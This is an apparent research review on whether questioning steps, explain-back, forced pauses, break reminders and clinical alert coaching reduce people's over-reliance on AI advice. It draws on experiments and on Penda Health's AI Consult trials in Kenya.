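Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers from the same person and for differences between people and tasks. As printed, this model shows the assumption group with the lowest accuracy, whereas the main results show it with the highest. The most likely explanation is that they modeled wrong answers instead of right ones.

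| | Adjusted accuracy as printed | If the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption questions | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 42% | 58% |
| No question | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | 58% | 42% |

If the coding is reversed, the groups are in the same order as in the unadjusted results. A reversal would also explain why the model shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the unadjusted results show them doing worse.

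If this is right, assumption questions may have raised accuracy by as much as 19 points compared with asking nothing. However, the paper gives p = 0.002 for this difference in one place and p = 0.33 after correction in another. Correcting for comparisons among four groups would normally raise 0.002 only to about 0.01. Until someone rechecks the analysis, we can't tell from the adjusted figures whether the questions work.

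### Why assumption questions may work better

Assumption questions direct users to something they can check. In separate interviews, one participant skimmed the AI's analysis of the product reviews and didn't know how to start evaluating it. When the question directed them back to a particular step, they realised that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the reviews. What-if questions ask users to imagine how a change would affect the rest of the plan, which takes more effort and may never lead them to the actual mistake. Interviewees often treated these questions as a general request to double-check.

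The two kinds of question also differed in how much information they gave the user. GPT-4o wrote the assumption options for each step, including one deliberately wrong option, while the what-if questions came from a fixed template. A list of assumptions can point to a problem that the user would have missed. For example, if a plan for summarising a complaint leaves out the customer's deadline, just reading the option "The AI assumed that timing was unimportant" could alert the user to the omission. A fairer comparison would have users state the assumptions unaided, or would give the what-if group equally specific questions.

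Answering both questions did not significantly reduce over-reliance, even though people rated the combination as more helpful than either question alone. These differences in ratings remained significant after correction. The paper also reports that users found what-if questions more helpful than assumption questions, but that difference was not significant. In the interviews, where 12 people tried each kind, six preferred assumption questions, four preferred what-if questions and one preferred neither. A company that chose by user ratings would probably ask both questions, which would take more of its employees' time without any clear benefit.

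Answering the questions seems to take modest extra effort. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and people rated the assumption question as less mentally demanding than the combination. But participants answered these questions for only five tasks. The questions would probably become more tiresome if they appeared before every email draft.

### Reasoning before the code appears

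Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) compared ways of keeping novice programmers engaged with AI-written code. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the most effective was "Lead and Reveal", which takes learners through a solution's structure step by step and has them explain their reasoning before the code appears.

This method is closer to own-answer-first than to explain-back, because learners can't reword code they haven't seen. A learner who has already decided that a program needs to handle an empty list may notice if the AI's code doesn't. But Ghosh and colleagues describe the work as focused on learning and skill, so it is better evidence that the method prevents passive copying than that it helps people find bugs.

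A partial explanation requires less of the user. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that leave out some of the AI's reasoning, so that people have to fill in the rest. For example, a system might recommend an anti-clotting drug and cite only one of the patient's test results. The doctor would have to work out how the other findings fit, and might discover that the blood pressures are inconsistent with the recommendation.

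Ghosh and colleagues discuss partial explanations together with contrastive ones, which explain why the AI chose one option over a plausible alternative. They report that these approaches have reduced over-reliance and, in some cases, supported longer-term learning without lowering immediate accuracy. Unlike explain-back, a partial explanation doesn't require users to write anything, so they can accept the answer and ignore what the explanation leaves out.

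### Catching errors or learning

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing abilities from forming new ones. Catching an AI's mistake depends mostly on existing abilities, while an unaided test after practice can show whether people have formed new ones. The three experiments described in most detail above each measured only one of the two.

| | Participants | Wrong AI output | What the researchers measured |
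|---|---|---|---|
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | 85 | None planted | Understanding, immediately after each task |
| Chen and colleagues | 92 | None planted | Unaided calculus, in the same session |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 | In three of five tasks | Whether people noticed errors |

The evidence therefore supports explain-back almost entirely as a way to learn, and questioning an AI's output mostly as a way to catch errors. Neither learning trial included a delayed test, so the trials don't show whether the better explanations in calculus would have lasted a week.

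Other research is easily mistaken for evidence about over-reliance. For example, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how closely 47 people's writing resembled an AI's suggestions. The researchers had made sure the suggestions were accurate, so resemblance showed deference at most. They also built a writing tool that shows users how much of the AI's text they have kept, but only four people tried it.

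Better learning could eventually help people catch errors. Noticing that a calculus problem lacks necessary information is similar to noticing that an assistant has answered confidently without asking for an important detail. But researchers would have to test whether people who practise explaining question such answers.

Explaining an answer afterwards may also protect learning less well than working it out. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. The paper reports that those who requested help did worse once it was gone, and links weaker skill development to help that replaces people's own reasoning. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been learning less anyway. But if replaced reasoning is the problem, explain-back may come too late, because the AI has already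 solved the puzzle before the user starts explaining the solution.

A trial could measure both results by giving four groups the same assistant with the same occasional errors. One group would explain each answer back, one would say what might be wrong with it, one would do neither, and one would wait as long as an explanation usually takes. A week later, everyone would take a test without the assistant. The waiting group matters because explaining an answer also delays accepting it, and the delay might account for part of any benefit.

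## Does a forced pause or a break help?

A forced pause can help people who would otherwise have to rush, but there is little evidence that it helps people who already have enough time. How people use the pause seems to matter more than its length. The effect of break reminders on reliance is unknown.

### Three kinds of cooldown

A delay before the advice appears gives the doctor with the chest-pain patient time to form her own diagnosis. It may also change her opinion of the AI, because people draw conclusions from how long an answer takes. If the delay annoys her enough, she may stop consulting the AI.

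A delay before she can accept the advice helps only if she already has some doubt and uses the time to look for findings that don't fit it, such as the unequal blood pressures. If she has no doubt, she will probably just wait until she can accept it.

A break reminder isn't tied to any particular answer. It could make her less tired or weaken a habit of asking the AI first, but it gives her no reason to look at the blood pressures again.

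### Waiting for the advice to appear

The main evidence for delaying advice comes from before chat assistants were common. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) varied how quickly an algorithm responded while people used it for simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less", according to *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), a thesis on the same studies. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

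This is a better result than less deference alone, because people became more selective. But they were distinguishing good algorithms from bad ones, which is easier than noticing when a usually correct algorithm makes a mistake. A doctor may correctly conclude that her hospital's system is good and then follow it when it is wrong about a patient.

Other research suggests that a delay can also make people trust a good algorithm less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. People judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, but they judged a person's slow predictions to be more accurate. A delay that lowers trust in this way would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

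With today's AI models, a delay might even increase over-reliance. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, a report on a study of response times, warns that people who associate slow answers with quality may trust a slow system too much. This is plausible for chat assistants, many of which take longer on hard questions and display a "thinking" message. Adding an artificial delay to such an assistant in a hospital could make the assistant's wrong answers more convincing.

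Two experiments on answering first also delayed the AI's advice, but neither isolates the effect of waiting. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results for their 30-second wait with those for two other designs, and Kokje and colleagues showed delayed advice only to people who had disagreed with it.

### An extra click before the answer

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested an obstacle that adds effort but no fixed delay. They gave 100 Americans 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Everyone could press a button to see an LLM's answer. In one group, people who had beaten the LLM on a topic in a short quiz had to confirm their choice before seeing its answer on that topic. The confirmation message told them how many questions out of ten they and the LLM could each expect to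 get right.

People in this group looked at the LLM's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. Collins and colleagues call this a reduction in over-reliance, but they based this on how often people looked, and many of the answers people skipped were presumably right. They also didn't record what people would have answered alone, so they can't tell who needed the help. Some participants said they had looked only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

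The message may also have had more effect than the click. It told people they were better than the LLM, which is an accuracy cue like those given to doctors in Pakistan. This cue was rather unreliable because the quiz had only five questions per topic. Someone who knows 60% of the answers will get at least four out of five right about a third of the time, so some people's scores probably overstated how much they knew.

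The cue also affected topics it wasn't meant for. Nobody scored high enough on the biology quiz to get the message about biology, yet people in this group still looked at fewer of the LLM's biology answers. They may have concluded from the other topics that the LLM was poor in general, or that they were good in general. Similarly, a warning that an assistant is weak in one specialty could lead doctors in a clinic to ignore it in another where it is better than they are.

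### More time with the advice on screen

Rastogi and colleagues, whose model of anchoring includes a weight for the AI's answer, also ran two experiments on time, expecting people to move further from a wrong answer if they had longer. In the first, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more with an AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate but had reversed eight of its correct predictions, so it was right in only 58% of the test cases.

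Each participant had 10 seconds per case for a quarter of the cases, and 15, 20 and 25 seconds for the other quarters, in random order. People disagreed with the planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The trend across all four times amounts to a rise of about 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 27).

These times were deadlines as well as waits. A pilot study had suggested that the task needed at least about 10 seconds and that 25 seconds was enough, so the experiment mainly shows that people defer to the AI more when they have to hurry. A cooldown button gives extra time to people who may already have enough time. Only 15 of the 47 participants said they had frequently used all the time available.

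The extra time also seems to have helped only with the planted errors, which the researchers had put in medium-difficulty cases that participants had learned to judge. The other 28 cases included seven mistakes the AI had made on its own. Participants disagreed with the AI in about 10% of these 28 cases, or about three, however long they had. Even if all of these disagreements were justified, participants missed more than half of the seven mistakes.

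Giving people 15 more seconds on each of 100 cases takes 25 minutes. Even if the 19-point gain on planted errors applied to all errors, people would catch only about one more error in that time with an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, and about four more with an AI that is wrong in 20%.

Rastogi and colleagues therefore proposed giving people more time only when the AI is unsure. They tested this in a second experiment with 479 participants and the same kind of task. The AI was right in 60% of the 40 cases, and participants had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked.

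| Group | Time per case | Right answers, all cases | Right answers when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 seconds if unsure, 10 if not | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds if unsure, 10 if not | 61.9% | 43.8% |

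More time by itself made almost no difference. When the AI was wrong and unsure, people with 25 seconds scored about one point higher than people with 17.5 seconds. People who had 25 seconds and also saw that the AI's confidence was "low" scored about six points higher than those who had only the extra time, but still much lower than people who worked without AI. No group saw the confidence label without the extra time, so the label may have produced the whole gain. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

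Unexplained pauses may also have made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was confident. People who had longer only when the AI was unsure, but didn't know why, agreed with it on 84% of the cases where it was confident, compared with about 88% in the constant and random groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its worst predictions.

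### Is time or motivation scarcer?

People may also lack a reason to check an AI's answer, and extra time doesn't give them one. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, tested time and motivation separately with a chat assistant. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. A well-known example asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

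Participants could consult the assistant on all but one question. Hidden instructions made the assistant give wrong answers to about half of the questions. In one experiment, 228 of 485 participants had 30 seconds per question and the others had no time limit. In another, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

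| | No time limit | 30-second limit | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the question without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right on questions with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting the AI | 74.6% | 72.3% | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Followed right advice after consulting the AI | 80.3% | 67.4% | 87.6% | 92.2% |

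The time limit made people less accurate with and without the AI, but it didn't make them more likely to follow wrong advice. Even with unlimited time, people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about three times out of four. Another minute probably wouldn't have helped them much, since they could already take as long as they wanted.

The bonus and feedback had a larger effect. People became more selective, rejecting wrong advice more than twice as often and following right advice slightly more often. Most forcing steps are meant to produce this pattern, but few do. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably, as the same people were right 64.2% of the time without AI but only 45.5% of the time when the assistant was available and wrong.

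Together, the two experiments suggest that participants lacked motivation more than time. But the bonus and the feedback were always given together, and feedback does more than motivate people. Someone who has just learned that the assistant misled her has good reason to doubt its next answer, even without a bonus. Participants also had little else at stake. An emergency doctor already has a strong reason to get the diagnosis right, and she may lack time instead.

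*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (2020), which tested ways of improving judgement without AI, had similar results on time. It found unclear evidence of a small benefit from slowing people down, a small benefit from rewarding accuracy, and a larger harm from rushing them. If a clinic gives its doctors too little time per patient, reducing the workload may therefore help more than adding a pause to the software, since the pause would use up part of the same short appointment.

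Mathematics tutoring software can easily give immediate feedback because it has the correct answers. Immediate feedback is harder to give in an office, and in medicine the right diagnosis may take weeks to emerge. A hospital could still test its staff with occasional practice cases and tell them which of the AI's errors they missed.

Shaw and Nave's experiments used a chat assistant but shortened people's time instead of adding a pause. Park and Rastogi and their colleagues varied time without a chat assistant, and Collins and colleagues used an LLM but imposed no fixed delay. So none of these studies shows what a timed delay does in a current chat assistant, either before its answer appears or before the user can accept it.

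### Time-outs and checklists in medicine

A diagnostic time-out can be an empty pause, or it can give the doctor something to do, such as working through a checklist. Trials without AI have had mixed results, but the more successful time-outs tend to give the doctor a specific task or information she lacks.

Teaching doctors to slow down on their own has a poor record. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial with 191 final-year medical students in Canada. A group of 145 attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases: stopping the search after finding one diagnosis, and choosing a common diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. They practised monitoring their own thinking and countering each bias. The other 46 got the same time for private study.

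In an exam more than three weeks later, the training made no measurable difference. In cases with two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second. In cases where a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the right one. Most students in both groups also named a second diagnosis when there was none (64% of the trained students and 77% of the others).

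The trial's researchers assigned students according to when they took the course instead of at random, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Sherbino and colleagues point out that students may also be the wrong people to train, because beginners already reason slowly and may not know enough.

With a checklist on the screen, people don't have to remember the training. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten vignettes with or without a checklist called SLOW. After each case, the checklist group had to answer four questions before continuing: were they sure, what information was missing, could the opposite be true, and what would the worst case be?

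People with the SLOW checklist solved 2.8 cases on average, compared with 3.1 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took only about 11 seconds longer per case, which could also be chance, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some just clicked through the checklist. About three-quarters of the 300 people who started dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Yet in separate interviews, doctors who tried SLOW felt it made them more careful and accurate.

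Deliberate reflection takes more work. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a procedure in which the doctor gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and the expected findings that are absent. She then does the same for other possible diagnoses. With the chest-pain patient, she would have to list the unequal blood pressures as evidence against a heart attack. The paper cites two reviews in which this procedure was among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnosis.

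Pausing to reflect doesn't always help. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, compared short and long guided reflection with first impressions among 186 students and found no improvement in accuracy. In dermatology, *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that reflection made students more accurate but hardly changed their confidence, so they were no better at knowing when they might be wrong. That is a drawback for work with an AI, because doctors have to know when to doubt their own judgment as well as the system's.

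*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) estimated from 26 studies that these tools can slightly improve accuracy. Some of that benefit may come from knowledge that a tool supplies. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a randomised experiment, found that a list of possible diagnoses for the patient's symptom could help, but only if it included the right one. The review *Diagnostic Reasoning* (2013) concludes that slowing down and learning about biases don't reduce errors, while applying more relevant knowledge has had some success. The later results for deliberate reflection suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic about structured reflection, but it fits the weak results for simply taking longer.

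These trials tested whether doctors could correct their own first impressions. Correcting an AI's answer could be easier, since people may be readier to criticise someone else's reasoning, or harder, since the answer comes with a fluent argument. A hospital that wants a cooldown would do better to have doctors spend it on a short version of deliberate reflection, such as naming one finding that doesn't fit the AI's diagnosis, than to have them wait out a countdown. The cooldown would then be largely a questioning step like those Ghosh and colleagues tested.

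### Reminders to take a break

Companies introduced break reminders out of concern about long, emotionally intense conversations with chatbots, and wrong advice was at most a secondary reason. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, had already introduced a notice for users who spend an hour in a session.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires break reminders for some users of companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user to take a break and state that it is not human at least every three hours. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a notice at least every three hours, but that notice only has to say that the user isn't communicating with a human. California's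 law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it doesn't cover most office assistants.

None of the experiments described above tested a break reminder, and there may be no published trial that measured its effect on reliance or decisions. A company can easily count how many people end a session after seeing a reminder, but this only indicates how long they used the assistant. A student who takes a ten-minute break and then copies the remaining answers has relied on the assistant just as much, despite spending less time with it.

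A reminder after three hours is also unlikely to have a large effect on reliance because it would come far too late. The specialists in the PreA trial read the chatbot's report for 15 seconds, and people in the experiments by Liu and colleagues did worse alone after a session of less than 15 minutes. To find out whether an earlier reminder helps, researchers could randomly assign students to see one after 20 minutes or not at all, plant a few errors in the assistant's later answers, and test everyone without the assistant a week later.

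## Do people keep following these steps in real clinics, schools and offices?

People often skip these steps or click through them when they can. A clinic can get staff to respond more often by tracking and coaching them, but nobody has yet shown that this makes patients healthier. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Since 2024, it has used an LLM-based tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes.

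Unlike most of the steps discussed so far, AI Consult is meant to make clinicians follow the AI more often. It checks a clinician's notes after she writes them and alerts her to possible mistakes. But like any hospital that adds a forcing step, Penda had to get busy people to respond to an interruption they could dismiss.

### When clinicians had to ask for advice

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers 258,106 visits in 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but averaged 21.7% for the whole period. According to the evaluation, overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool they have to ask for.

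Clinicians who did consult the system often left their notes unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from visits where clinicians had used this version. In 62% of them, the clinician did not change the notes, although some may have needed no change.

The same review provides a rare, rough measure of over-reliance in live care. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. If each of those visits had one harmful recommendation, about 58% of the recommendations ended up in clinicians' notes. This may overstate over-reliance, because some clinicians could have planned the same treatment before asking the tool. The tool also fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 visits.

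Penda's own audit of 100 earlier cases found no unsafe advice. If the tool gave harmful advice in 7.8% of those cases too, an audit of that size would almost certainly have found some. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool's advice changed between the two reviews.

### Alerts that appear by themselves

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks every visit automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When the clinician finishes a section of her notes, such as the diagnosis or medications, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problems. A yellow bell means it found a moderate problem, and the clinician can choose whether to read the details. A red alert pops up for a serious problem, and she has to acknowledge it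 before continuing. She can then leave her decision as it is or change it, and the tool checks again if she makes a change.

Even the optional yellow alerts can matter. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose fever and blocked nose looked like a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led the clinician to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

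Penda needed several attempts to get the timing and number of alerts right. It first checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to reverse it. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check, which trapped clinicians in a series of pop-ups.

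Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. They tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning at least one of the tool's final checks was still red.

In the first month, the pop-ups made little difference. Both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, though only one group was supposed to see the alerts. In March, Penda began coaching the clinicians who had the tool. Colleagues who used it well gave advice, and managers discussed cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician also learned how her left-in-red rate compared with her colleagues' rates. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

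The 10% of clinicians with the lowest left-in-red rates got theirs down to zero, while those who left the most visits in red slipped back towards the end. The study ended seven weeks after coaching began, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would have lasted without coaching. In an emergency department pilot described in *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, clinicians' use of an LLM tool declined steadily over four weeks.

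### The tool or the coaching?

To see whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the percentage fewer errors they found in the notes of clinicians who had it than in the notes of those who didn't.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
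| Choosing tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

Korom and colleagues see the larger reductions as evidence that coaching worked. The fall in visits left in red supports this, but the error rates are less clear. The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could have been due to chance. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that chance could also explain the improvement in both error rates between the two periods.

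Other things changed at about the same time. During the first month, Penda made the tool faster because its answers had often arrived too late to be useful. Red alerts also hadn't always been visible. An infant with low oxygen died during this period after the tool produced several red alerts, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. Clinicians had also had a month to get used to the tool before coaching began. Separating the effect of coaching from these other changes would take a trial that gives every clinician the finished tool and coaches a randomly chosen half.

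The results after March therefore show the combined effect of the tool and coaching, which was about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The effect is large partly because the raters found so many errors. The figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped to write it.

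Another drawback of coaching people to clear red alerts is that it rewards deference. A clinician can clear an alert by improving the treatment, but also by following bad advice or adding a detail to her notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the physicians rated notes without watching the consultations.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red for at least one section fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among the others. However, the clinicians with the tool knew it was still checking their work, so this doesn't show whether they would avoid these mistakes without it.

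### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool's effect on patients' outcomes in all 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts.

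The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the tool group but only 9% of the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the difference could be due to chance.

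The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. One of them told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Some clinicians in the comparison group had also probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before this one began. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

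The quality of care recorded in the notes did improve. When six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both diagnosis and treatment. This agrees with the earlier study and suggests that the tool can help without ongoing coaching, although many of the clinicians had received some coaching a few weeks before.

The same physicians examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Since the advice was usually good, the main problem was probably under-reliance, and an extra step that made clinicians more suspicious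 of the alerts could have made care worse.

### Why doctors override drug alerts

Prescribing software warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations long before LLMs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts of all kinds and 56.3% to 95.6% of drug interaction alerts. Even for "very severe" interactions, prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

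Many of these overrides are sensible. When pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. A single pair of blood-thinning drugs caused almost half of the alerts, and the software often did not account for relevant facts about the patient. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers American primary care practices, reviewers judged 68.2% of sampled overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often.

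Doctors who override an alert may still heed its warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as the alert recommended, though some may have just picked the quickest option.

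The danger is that a doctor who is usually right to dismiss an alert will stop reading them. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, describe how this could happen with a simple model. They assume that each time advice tells a user something she already knew, her chance of following the next piece of advice falls by 30%. Starting from certainty, five unnecessary messages in a row reduce it to about 17%:

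1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

A message that then corrects a mistake raises her chance of following the next one to about 42%. These numbers are assumptions, since Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model on people. The override rates above also don't show how any doctor's behaviour changed over time. Still, the model illustrates why a step that is useful the first time may do little by the hundredth. If an AI is right 95% of the time, people asked to explain its answers will be explaining a right answer 19 times out of 20, and they may start to write the same sentence each time.

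### Students who leave study mode

Students can often change tools if they dislike a feature, while a clinician who dislikes a pop-up usually has to keep using her clinic's software. ChatGPT has a "study mode" that guides students with questions instead of just giving them answers, but they can switch back to the ordinary assistant at any time. *Relying on LLMs* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research for the claim that students often do this. It doesn't give a rate, so this is evidence that students switch, but not of how common switching is.

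The benefit of a guarded tutor shrinks as more students switch to an ordinary chatbot. In the Turkish trial, where students couldn't switch, the guarded tutor's advantage over ordinary GPT-4 was five points on the exam. If 40% of students had switched and then done as badly as the ordinary GPT-4 group, the average advantage would have fallen to three points. The loss could be larger, because the students most likely to switch may be those who copy the most answers when a tutor lets them.

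Lin and colleagues suggest turning such restrictions on by default and making the tutor more game-like and empathetic so that students don't abandon it. Defaults should help students who never look for another mode, but not those determined to get an answer before a deadline. Some instructors now include records of students' LLM use in their grading, which gives students a reason to show their thinking. However, a student can get the answer from one assistant and then submit a careful conversation with another, a problem that an exam without AI avoids.

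### What an office can learn from its logs

An office can require employees to confirm that they have reviewed an AI's draft before sending it, but a record of the confirmation shows only that someone clicked. Similarly, clinicians at Penda could acknowledge a red alert without dealing with the problem.

A better approach may be to record whether a problem remains after the review, as Penda's left-in-red rate does. For example, if software flags a missing deadline in an AI-written reply to a customer, the office could log how often employees send such replies with the deadline still missing, and compare the first week with the tenth. Someone would also need to recheck a random sample of unflagged replies, because employees could respond to every flag and still miss other errors.

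### The cost across a working day

Delays that seem trivial in an experiment can add up over a full day. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that pace, a clinician seeing one patient at a time for eight hours would see about 29 patients with the tool instead of 37. She would spend about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although that time would also prevent some diagnostic errors. Korom and colleagues found that the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool ran many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to the alerts.

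In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians may have become quicker with the tool, or they may have spent less time on alerts because nobody was coaching them to clear every red one. The LLM cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the tool group.

Clinicians can like a tool and still find it tiring. All 36 who answered the first study's survey about AI Consult said it improved their care, but another 21 with access didn't respond. Some complained about too many alerts and the amount of detail they had to write. These complaints were milder than users' dislike of forcing designs, perhaps because AI Consult offers clinicians help with mistakes instead of delaying an answer they want.

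### Adding a step only when an error is likely

Selective friction can limit this burden by showing the step only when an error is likely or would be especially serious. In this invented example, an office worker uses an AI for 40 decisions a day, and the AI is wrong in 5% of them, or two a day. The step takes one minute. When it appears with a wrong answer, it leads her to catch the error 30% of the time. The table compares showing the step for every decision with showing it only when software predicts an error.

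| When the step appears | Minutes per day | Errors caught per day | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 40 | 0.60 | 67 |
| Good signal (flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones) | 5.4 | 0.48 | 11 |
| Weak signal (flags 50% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones) | 12.4 | 0.30 | 41 |

With the good signal, the worker keeps most of the benefit in about an eighth of the time. She might also take the step more seriously because she sees it less often. But she could start to treat the absence of a step as a sign that the answer is safe, and then accept more of the errors the software doesn't flag.

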